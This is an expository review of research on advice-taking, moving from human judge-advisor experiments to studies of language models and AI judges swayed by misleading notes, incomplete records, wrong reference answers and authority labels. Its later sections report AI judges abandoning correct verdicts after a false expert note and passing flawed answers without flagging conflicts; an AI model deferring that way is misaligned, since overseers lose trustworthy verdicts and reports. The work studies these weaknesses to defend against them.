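Besides discounting advice, people give some weight to advice they know is useless. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges moved their estimates towards advice they had been told beforehand was useless. Schultze's 2010 dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), had already found that participants did not completely discount numbers they believed a computer had generated at random, even though they knew the numbers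 had no validity.

The 2017 paper explains this movement by anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number that a person has just considered, even an arbitrary one. On this account, reading the advice is enough to pull the final estimate towards it, whether or not the judge wants to use it. Researchers still disagree about why anchors have this effect. A common explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it but stop too early. However, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence for this one-way adjustment.

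The judges might also have moved towards the advice on purpose, perhaps because some doubted that it was really useless or felt they ought to take some notice of it. To separate this from anchoring, Schultze and colleagues controlled for intentional use of the advice in their analysis, and the movement remained. The researchers also found that the anchoring effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice. That is hard to explain as deliberate use, because a judge who wants to be accurate has more reason to follow a better advisor.

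The two processes explain how people can underuse good advice and overuse bad advice. Suppose anchoring adds 0.1 to the weight of any advice, and deliberate use adds 0.3 for an excellent advisor and nothing for a useless one. The excellent advisor then gets a weight of 0.4 when the right weight might be 0.8, and the useless one gets 0.1 instead of 0. These numbers are invented, but they produce a narrow range like the one Bailey and colleagues found.

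An unwanted weight of 0.1 on advice is harmless as long as the advisor's spread is below about 4.4 times the judge's own, but the spread of a random number can easily exceed that. A judge who always used 0.32, the average weight for advisors with a poor description, would do worse than with no advice once the advisor's spread was more than about 2.3 times the judge's own.

Social motives may add to the overuse. In one experiment, even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. The experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for a possible mistake. Neither motive depends on whether the advice is accurate. But these motives can't replace anchoring as an explanation for why people move towards a random number, because there is nobody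 to offend or share the blame with.

### Why people favour their own answers

Yaniv's explanation for discounting is that people know why they gave their first answer but see only the advisor's number. If they weight each answer by the evidence they can find for it, they will usually favor their own. This fits the finding that students who knew more gave advice less weight. In his first study, the more accurate half of the students gave advice an average weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others.

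In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation by presenting people's own answers as someone else's. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their answers again, each next to an answer supposedly from another participant. For one country, the other participant's answer was actually the person's own, and the answer labelled as theirs was an arbitrary number. Afterwards, 76 of the participants said they hadn't noticed the switch.

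The supposed advice was those 76 people's own answer, yet they gave it an average weight of only 0.39. On average, they stayed closer to a number they had never chosen. If people stick to their first answers because they remember good reasons for them, these people should have moved most of the way towards the supposed advice.

This weight was still higher than the 0.23 they gave to real advice on the other questions. They may have remembered their reasons, but familiarity could also explain the difference, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. In a second experiment, Trouche and colleagues made both numbers familiar by using the person's real answers for two different countries. The weight on the swapped answer fell to 0.26, close to the 0.20 on ordinary questions.

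People might instead invent reasons for whatever answer they believe is theirs. Trouche and colleagues reasoned that this would take time, so they ran another experiment asking participants to answer as quickly as possible. People discounted the advice just as much. The test is weak, however, because participants still took an average of 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction, and 5.4 seconds may be enough time to think of a reason.

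Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, also found that people treat their own estimates differently from other people's. Participants averaged other people's estimates when combining them, but often ignored advice when revising their own. They received the same feedback about past accuracy in both tasks. They also overrated their ability relative to their advisors', but Trouche and colleagues point out that this didn't fully explain why they discounted the advice.

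Another explanation is anchoring. A person's first estimate may pull the final one towards it, as even a useless number can. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2012), asked people to estimate the calories in various foods from other people's opinions. Some could first form their own estimate, while others could not. Those who could not weighted the opinions more evenly and were more accurate, even though they felt less confident.

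Trouche and colleagues object that anchoring usually fades quickly, while discounting persists even when people do several other tasks between giving their first answer and seeing the advice. But in many of these experiments, including Yaniv's and their own, the screen showed the first answer again next to the advice, which could renew the anchor. The calorie experiments don't settle the matter, because a person without a first answer has neither an anchor nor an opinion to defend. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* notes that the explanations don't exclude one another.

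### Advice that is far from the first answer

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. In his second study, Yaniv gave students advice that was near, intermediate or far from their estimates, drawn from real answers to the same question. The more knowledgeable students gave near advice a weight of 0.33, intermediate advice 0.27 and far advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable students' weights showed no steady decline, at 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. Yaniv suggests that people who know a subject attribute a large disagreement to the advisor's error, while less knowledgeable people are more willing to think the error is their own.

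In six experiments, including the study of European capitals, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave the least weight to advice that was very near or very far from their own estimates, and the most to advice in between. People kept moving further in absolute terms as the advice got further away, but when it was very far, they moved a smaller share of the distance.

People with several advisors may choose whom to believe by how close each opinion is to their own first estimate. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed participants two, four or eight opinions at once, and the participants largely ignored the ones furthest from their own first estimate. The advice still made them more accurate, but less than it could have, because people whose first estimate is badly wrong will discard the advice that could correct it.

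Whether people should give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate depends on how the advisor's errors are distributed. If the judge's and the advisor's errors both follow bell curves with known spreads, the best weight is the same at every distance, so a judge who gives distant advice less weight loses accuracy. But if most advice is sound and some is wildly wrong, a large disagreement suggests the advice may be wrong, and a judge with a reliable first estimate should give distant advice less weight. The judge then needs to know how often advice is badly wrong.

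### Discounting as protection against bad advisors

Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that psychologists have been too quick to call it a mistake when people discount advice. People in laboratory experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory advisors may have interests of their own, and trusting the wrong person can be very harmful. Evolution and culture may therefore have led people to expect by default that their own information is safer to rely on. Jaquiery's computer models show that such a default can evolve under several plausible conditions, but not that it did evolve in people.

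A small share of misleading advisors can more than halve the weight a judge should give to advice. Suppose the judge and nine out of ten advisors have an expected squared error of 1, and all errors are independent. If every advisor were like these nine, the best weight would be 0.5. Now suppose the tenth is misleading and has errors five times as large, so its expected squared error is 25. The average squared error of the advice rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. If the judge can't tell which advisor is which and the misleading ones push up as often as down, the best constant weight is 1/(1 + 3.4), or about 0.23. This is within the 20–30% range of the early experiments.

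Jaquiery also tested whether people respond to the threat of deception. In one experiment, participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors. They were told that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. But a computer generated both advisors' estimates in the same way, as random draws centred on the correct year. Participants rated how honest they thought each piece of advice was.

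When participants had themselves rated a piece of advice honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.67 if it came from the advisor labeled honest and 0.48 if it came from the other advisor. This comparison includes only 15 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though an earlier study with the same design produced the same results. The suspicion also reduced accuracy. Participants' first estimates were off by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, so if the errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best weight was about 0.85.

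This experiment shows that a warning about deception makes people more cautious. It doesn't show that caution caused the discounting in Yaniv's studies, where the advice came from other students who had no reason to mislead anyone. Jaquiery would answer that people bring a general expectation into the laboratory and don't revise it over a few exchanges. This is hard to test because any discounting that remains after researchers rule out deception could still be a habit from outside the laboratory.

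Trouche and colleagues propose a similar defence, which they call vigilant conservatism. People doubt what others tell them by default, but can overcome the doubt if they trust the advisor or hear a good argument. The researchers cite several experiments in which people discounted advice less when judge and advisor could exchange arguments. The standard experiment gives people only a number from a stranger, with no reason to trust the stranger and no argument for the number, so it may show people at their most sceptical.

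Vigilance may help to explain why people discount a competent stranger's advice, but it can't explain why they move towards useless advice. People give too much weight to a number that the experimenter has openly called worthless, which is where discounting should work best if it were an effective defence. Vigilance doesn't stop a number they have already read from influencing them.

### What judges learn for later cases

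The weight of advice measures only how far a judge moves on the question at hand. Advice can also improve the judge's first answers to later questions. For example, a judge whose advisor gives a much longer distance between London and Rome may realize that their own estimates are all too short, and then make a better first estimate of the distance between Paris and Madrid. This can happen even if the judge gave no weight to the advice about London and Rome.

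*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments that tested for this effect. The first used 189 students' estimates of the distances between European capitals. All of the students answered the first ten questions without advice. On the next 20, some received advice from the same advisor throughout, some from an advisor drawn anew for each question, and some not at all. The group without advice also gave two estimates per question, so the researchers could distinguish between learning and practice.

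The advisors in this experiment were earlier participants, and the students didn't know how accurate they were. On average, the advice was off by 43% of the true distance, while the students' first estimates were off by 64%. The advisors were more accurate in only 56% of cases, but they made fewer extremely poor estimates. The worst advisor was off by an average of 146%, compared with 458% for the worst student.

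Across the three experiments, advice improved judges' first estimates on later questions, especially when the advice was good. Judges could learn from good advice even if nobody had told them how accurate the advisor was. Studies that compare only the first and final answers to the same question therefore miss part of the benefit of advice.

This kind of learning also has a risk. The researchers point out that a judge who always has the same poor advisor may adopt that advisor's bias. Even with a good advisor, the judge's first answers may become less independent of the advice. Suppose the judge and advisor each have an expected squared error of 1. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces it to 0.5, but if learning raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.75. The final answers will then be less accurate than before unless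 the judge's own errors have shrunk enough to compensate. The judge may also become more confident because the advisor agrees with it more often.

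## How far AI models move towards advice

Like people, AI models stick to a first answer when they can see that it is theirs. But when advice contradicts them, several models have moved further towards it than it warranted, whereas people usually move too little. AI judges have dropped correct verdicts because of a one-line note, but some have ignored the reference answer they were supposed to grade against.

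### A first answer, visible or hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) adapted the judge-advisor system to language models. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question offered two answers, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and the model chose correctly about three-quarters of the time.

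A second prompt described another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This advisor agreed with Gemma's first answer, picked the other one, or had its answer blanked out. Gemma then answered again. The researchers invented the advisor and set its answer and accuracy for each condition, so the experiment can test whether Gemma used the advice appropriately, given how the advisor was described, but not whether the advice made Gemma more accurate.

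The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer, which nobody can do with people. In half of the conditions the second prompt included that answer, and in the other half "xx" took its place, leaving Gemma with no record of what it had answered. In both cases the researchers knew how confident Gemma had been, which they had calculated from the probabilities it gave the two options.

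Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the prompt gave no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

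Gemma wasn't simply copying what it saw. In a second task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could always do. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. When they showed its real answer, it changed it 8.8% of the time.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Anchoring alone can't explain this, because an anchor should have an influence regardless of who produced it. The result resembles the experiment by Trouche and colleagues in which people stayed close to an arbitrary number that was labelled as the participants' own.

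Newer models also favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

### Compared with an ideal observer

Because the prompt stated the advisor's accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how confident an ideal Bayesian observer would be after the advice. Suppose a model is 75% confident in answer A, and an advisor with 70% accuracy picks B. The odds on A are 3 to 1 before the advice. The advice multiplies them by 3/7, which gives 9 to 7, so an ideal observer would still choose A, but with only 56% confidence.

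When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In the example, a fall of that size would leave the model 27% confident in A, so it would switch. Agreeing advice raised Gemma's confidence by 1.095 times the ideal amount.

The same overreaction shows in how confident Gemma could be and still switch answers. An ideal observer switches only if its confidence is below the advisor's stated accuracy, so it never switches for an advisor with 50% accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time for such an advisor when its confidence was below 0.77. For advisors with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96. People also move towards advice they know is useless, but usually by a small amount, whereas a model choosing between two answers can move only by switching to the other one.

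The table compares the models under opposing advice. The last two columns show each model's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal confidence, so a negative number means the advice moved the model too far.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Fall in confidence relative to ideal, hidden | Gap from ideal, hidden | Gap from ideal, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
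| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available | not available |

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, couldn't use the advice. It changed its answer more often when the advisor agreed with it (47.2%) than when the advisor disagreed (33.7%).

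These results make it hard to say that a model "over-trusts" or "under-trusts" advice in general. Gemma 3 12B overreacted to opposing advice when the first answer was hidden, used agreeing advice almost correctly, and stayed slightly too confident when advice opposed a first answer it could see. In the last case two errors nearly cancelled, because seeing the answer made Gemma too confident and the opposing advice made it too doubtful. A developer who tested only that case would think the model well calibrated and miss the overreaction that appears when the first answer is not in the prompt.

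An AI judge usually reads advice before giving a verdict, which is closest to the hidden condition. Asking for a verdict first would probably make the judge harder to sway, even when its first verdict was wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer. They doubt that deference is the whole explanation, because a deferential model would also give too much weight to agreement and wouldn't stick to its own answers when shown them. They have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but the models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

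### Judges shown an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the closest test of whether AI judges move towards a number they are shown. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores after seeing a random earlier score. The study used 20 texts, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Each judge scored every text many times with no note, with a note that it was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and the earlier score. With 185,271 valid judgments, the averages are precise for these 20 texts, but they may not hold for others.

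On the 0–5 scale, the full note lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score by 0.706 and GPT-4.1's by 0.411. With a score of 4 counted as a pass, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Llama 3.3 70B's score moved by only 0.025, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The judges' scores moved by about 0.05 on average for code review and about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. All eight models are old by now. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, and the other five in 2024.

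A person who treats an earlier score as evidence should move further after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. GPT-4.1 didn't do this on one piece of creative writing that the researchers examined closely. Its average score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. Seeing an earlier score raised the chance that its own score began with a 4 from 7% to nearly 100%, and that chance was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this response threshold-like because it depends on the presence of the note and hardly at all on the size of the number.

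The weight of advice would be a misleading measure for such a judge. If its final score is 4.36 in every case, it has moved 16% of the way from 5 towards an earlier score of 1.0, but 58% of the way towards one of 3.9. The judge would seem to trust the second advisor far more, even though it reacted identically to both. It may have done so because every earlier score was below the pass mark, so each note implied that an earlier attempt had failed. The note also added an attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop.

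Other results fit the threshold pattern less well. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of it, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted to the note. On a summarization text, the score GPT-4.1 gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, so the size of the earlier score mattered there.

None of the 20 texts had a correct score, so these shifts don't measure how many correct verdicts the note made wrong. To measure that, Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a compliance system, which people had sorted into three classes from compliant to prohibited. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors without the note but only 25 when the note included the classifier's wrong label, a drop of 48%.

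The classifier had judged the other 219 messages correctly, and for these the researchers put a wrong label in the note. GPT-4.1 got 167 messages right without the note, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%) when it saw the note. Every label in both tests was wrong, so the tests measure only the harm from bad advice. The classifier was right on about half of all messages, and in ordinary use its correct labels would presumably have prevented some errors.

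### Judges that can check the work

A judge might resist a false note if it could gather its own evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with judges that could run code, query databases and open files to decide whether an AI agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed the work first without a note, then with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

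The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but failed the agent because the supposed expert had failed it.

The four judges included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than any of the models in Kapetanovic's study. Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7, to classify the reversals. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. The other two judges, both open-weight models, more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence for the note.

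The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in to the advice on cases where they took more investigative steps, while the open-weight judges were less likely to. This is only a correlation, and harder cases may cause both longer investigations and more reversals. But it gives developers little reason to expect that telling a Claude judge to investigate further would solve the problem.

### Telling a judge to disregard advice

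The simplest defence is to tell the judge to ignore the advice. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summarization text, warning it that earlier scores and other notes must not influence its judgment. A note giving an earlier score lowered the average score by 0.43 under the ordinary prompt and by 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped GPT-4.1 from reacting to the size of the earlier score, but the presence of the note still lowered its own score. Asking it to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

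The warning worked better on the 219 messages with a wrong label in the note. Under the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label, whereas under the ordinary prompt the label reduced it from 76.3% to 68.5%. Even so, 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to the wrong label under the warning. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.6%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from the drop under the ordinary prompt. On the messages that the old classifier had misjudged, the wrong label still reduced the share that GPT-4.1 corrected under the warning from 29.7% to 22.5%.

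Such instructions also make models less likely to follow good advice. Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that earlier reviews overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts they corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. A checklist that made the judge cite evidence for each requirement had a smaller effect, reducing harmful reversals to 16% and helpful ones to 19%.

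The value of the one-line instruction depends on how often the judge is right when it disagrees with the note. If the judge is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, then without the instruction the note leads it to abandon about 14 correct verdicts and fix 6 wrong ones, a net loss of 8 correct verdicts. With the instruction, the judge abandons 4 correct verdicts and fixes about 2 wrong ones, a net loss of 2.

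If the judge is right in only 50 of the 100 disagreements, the note leads it to abandon 9 correct verdicts and fix 15 wrong ones, a net gain of 6. The instruction would cut that gain to about 3.5. At these rates, the instruction helps only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of disagreements, so a developer who doesn't know how often the judge is right in them can't tell whether to expect a benefit. Brown and colleagues also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading advice.

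### Records that leave something out

The notes in these experiments made false claims, but advice can also mislead by omission. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) showed this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using 48 pairs of internet standards in which a newer document had replaced an older one. For each pair, they gave a judge an answer that cited the old document as the current standard, along with the title, date and abstract of both documents. The judge had to decide whether the answer was valid on a given date.

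In some conditions the judge also received a line from an amendment record, which lists the documents that others have replaced. With a correct record, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. For those 24 pairs, the record listed the old document as "in force", though the judge could still see both documents. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

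| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with the documents alone, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The third column shows that a record can mislead judges without being false. They missed most of the errors even though "No replacement recorded" was a true statement about the record.

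The drop is large enough that a fairly good record could be worse than none. Suppose a judge catches outdated citations at the rates in the experiment, whatever share of replacements the record contains. The record would then need to contain about 93% of the replacements for GPT-5.5 to catch as many outdated citations as it did from the documents alone. The required share is about 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 67% for Gemma and 63% for Claude.

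This calculation counts only the missed errors, but the record also prevented false alarms. The researchers included 48 correct answers that cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Given only the documents, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these answers and Gemini to 6. With the record, neither objected to any. When the record came with a warning that it was incomplete, they again objected to 8 and 6. The warning seems to have made these judges rely on the documents instead of the record. A judge that weighed both might have caught the missed errors without raising the false alarms.

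For most of the missed errors, the judge also passed the answer without mentioning that the record and the documents disagreed. The reply format may have contributed, since it had no code for such a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations. GPT-5.5 used it for two, Gemma for three and Claude for none, so a person reading their verdicts would rarely have learned that there was anything to check.

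### Wrong reference answers

Judges don't always follow the reference answer they are given, which they are supposed to treat as correct when grading other answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade against them. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a random one was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. The judge should then mark an answer naming the replacement as correct and one naming Buffon as wrong.

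Many judges graded by what they knew instead of by the reference answer. Random replacements for the reference lowered GPT-4o's agreement with it by 27 to 49 percentage points across four sets of questions. Llama 3.3 70B followed the reference in only 36% of cases on a set of science questions, less often than if it had guessed. The most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the wrong reference. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops, of 8 to 22 points for GPT-4o.

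Three further results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the drop. The drop nearly vanished when the wrong reference matched what a judge already believed. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to be less sure about.

A stronger instruction to follow the reference helped GPT-4o somewhat, reducing its drop on one set of questions from 37 points to 23. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible replacements, but with random ones it mostly made GPT-4o rely more on its own knowledge, and the drop on the science questions grew from 49 points to 66.

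Lee and colleagues count all this as failure because the judges were told to grade against the reference. That is reasonable when the reference defines the right answer, for example because a fact has changed since the judge was trained. But an overseer that receives a false claim as advice should reject it, so the same behaviour would be a success. The more recent reasoning models in the study followed the false reference more closely. GPT-5's agreement fell by only 0.4 to 2.8 points with random replacements, and that of a reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B fell by 2 to 14 points. The study can't show whether these models would also follow a false claim they were free to question.

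Even a correct reference can mislead a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with one right answer. On summaries, where many different texts can be acceptable, a judge that saw a reference summary instead of the original article did no better than one that saw neither. A judge that saw both appeared to rely mainly on the reference.

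### Why judges follow some advice and refuse other advice

How far a model moves towards advice seems to depend partly on how well it knows the subject, not only on which model it is. GPT-4o gave in to opposing advice about latitudes 84% of the time even when it could see its own answer, yet in Lee's experiment it often refused to accept a wrong reference. Kumaran and colleagues had made the latitude questions harder for GPT-4o until it answered only 78% correctly, whereas it knew many of the facts in Lee's questions well. Gemma's behaviour fits this explanation, since it gave in below a certain level of confidence and held firm above it.

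Low confidence may also explain why Shah's judges followed the record. To catch an outdated citation, a judge had to infer from two abstracts that one document had replaced another, and an entry reading "in force" could easily sway it. Scores for creative writing are even less certain, because no fact settles whether a piece deserves a 4 or a 5. In Kapetanovic's study, the judges moved least on code review, where errors are often easier to establish.

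Brown's results don't fit this explanation well. The Claude judges had usually found the decisive evidence and stated the right conclusion before they deferred. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports something similar for AI agents that receive advice during a task. When asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They could tell the two apart, but malicious advice could still sway them. Better knowledge may not be enough for judges like these, because they can assess advice correctly and still fail to act on that assessment.

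How the prompt presents the advice may matter as much as what the judge knows. Shah and colleagues point out that their judges had no reason to suspect that the record was incomplete, so trusting it was defensible. The judges may also have noticed the short, explicit entry more than the evidence in the abstracts, or treated it as part of the question. For three of the four judges, the warning results fit better with the explanation that they had no reason to doubt the record. Those judges went back to the documents once they knew the record had gaps, even though the entry was as short and explicit as before.

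That warning was also more specific than the one Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1. It named a particular defect, and the judge had both documents to check. GPT-4.1 was told only to disregard earlier scores, and had no correct score to compare with its own. A warning may work better when it tells the judge what is wrong with the advice and where to find better evidence.

The studies used different judges and tasks, so they can't separate these explanations. A direct test would show the same judges each false claim as a reference answer, a record entry and a reviewer's note, and would include both questions they know well and questions they don't.

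## Signs that an advisor is reliable

A judge that can't check advice can still look for signs that the advisor is reliable. A sign helps only if reliable advisors show it more often than unreliable ones. Suppose 80% of reliable advisors give detailed reasons and 40% of unreliable ones do. Detailed reasons then double the odds that an advisor is reliable. If unreliable advisors start giving them just as often, the sign becomes worthless. So a long record of correct verdicts, which is hard to build up without being accurate, is a better sign than a claim of expertise, which any advisor can make.

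### Track record

A record of past answers measures accuracy directly, and even a short one can be enough when advisors differ widely. Suppose one advisor got nine of its last ten predictions right and another got five. A judge that initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely should be about 97% sure that the first advisor is more accurate. If the scores were eight and six, it should be only 82% sure.

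According to *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and then revise it asymmetrically, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than it gains one. This asymmetry can be justified. If good advisors are right 95% of the time and poor ones 70%, a correct answer multiplies the odds that an advisor is good by about 1.4 and a mistake divides them by 6, so one mistake cancels about six correct answers.

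However, advisors' reputations don't always fall fast enough. Kämmer and colleagues describe a forecasting task in which people initially overrated their advisors, corrected this slowly, and relied on them more than the advisors' records justified.

Language models have had trouble with such records too. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100.

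The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. Each was the more accurate one in half of the trials, so a model that followed the records would have bet on them equally often. Instead, the models favoured the algorithm, even though they had said they trusted it less than the expert. They bet on it 69.9% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. The preference disappeared when the researchers called both predictors algorithms, which suggests that the human label caused it.

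Those models date from 2024. In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests with six newer models, a larger and a smaller version of each of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The table shows how likely a model was to bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the regressions that Bo and colleagues fitted to the two sets of bets.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
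|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The remaining bias towards the algorithm could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The newer models also no longer trusted humans more, and they more often rated the algorithm above the human. But a gap between 90% and 50% is easy to see, so the test doesn't show how well these models would compare two advisors with similar records.

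A model that sees only one past result from an advisor may react to the advisor's label as well as to the result. In *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), GPT-4 combined numerical predictions from two sources over many rounds, and each time it saw how far off both had been in the previous round. It gave a source labelled as human 1.2 to 2.5 points less weight out of 100 than an unidentified source, depending on the condition. This effect is small, since the weights typically varied by 16 to 21 points for other reasons.

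When both sources made large errors, GPT-4 penalised human and machine errors about equally, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it punished human errors more severely. In their regression, each extra unit of previous error lowered the weight GPT-4 gave to advice by 0.289 points for a human source and 0.301 for a machine source. Advice labelled as coming from a machine had more weight because it started higher. GPT-4's trust ratings were a poor guide to its behaviour, because in the same condition the human label lowered the weight without clearly changing the rating. A developer who wants to know how far a judge trusts an advisor should therefore measure how the judge uses the advice rather than ask the judge.

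### Labels

Most judges see only a description of the advisor, not its track record. People respond to such descriptions, though often less than real differences in accuracy would justify. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how strongly a label alone affects a language model's answers. They asked four models 300 yes/no questions from each of three collections. The prompt ended with a line stating that one, three, five or nine others, described as friends, experts or other language models, had all given the same answer. It gave no reasons for that answer.

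For each question and label, the researchers chose at random whether the unanimous answer was right or wrong, so the supposed experts, friends and other models were all right half the time. Real experts would normally be right more often, so following them more would be sensible. But an experiment with real advice couldn't separate the effect of the word "expert" from the effect of better answers. Because accuracy was the same under every label here, any difference in results between labels must come from the label itself.

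The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had agreed on it. Because there were only two possible answers, a model that would have been wrong anyway also counts as following the advice. The second column therefore gives the four models' error rates without advice.

| Questions | Wrong without advice | Nine wrong "experts" | Nine wrong "other models" |
|---|---|---|---|
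| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

On reading comprehension, nine other models raised the error rate by about five percentage points, while nine experts raised it by about 25. The results for friends were within two points of those for other models.

For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On reading comprehension, nine opposing experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. These shifts would be right if the sources were independent and the experts were 71% accurate, the other models 60% and the friends 56%.

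Whether this deference is a mistake depends on what the model had reason to believe. If nine independent experts with 80% accuracy really had agreed, the odds that they were right would be about 260,000 to 1, and a model that was 90% sure of its own answer should have switched every time. By that standard, the models followed the experts too little. However, the reading comprehension prompts included the passage that settled the question, so the models could have checked the experts' answer. The experiment shows how much a label can influence a model, but it doesn't establish how much weight a model should give a genuine label.

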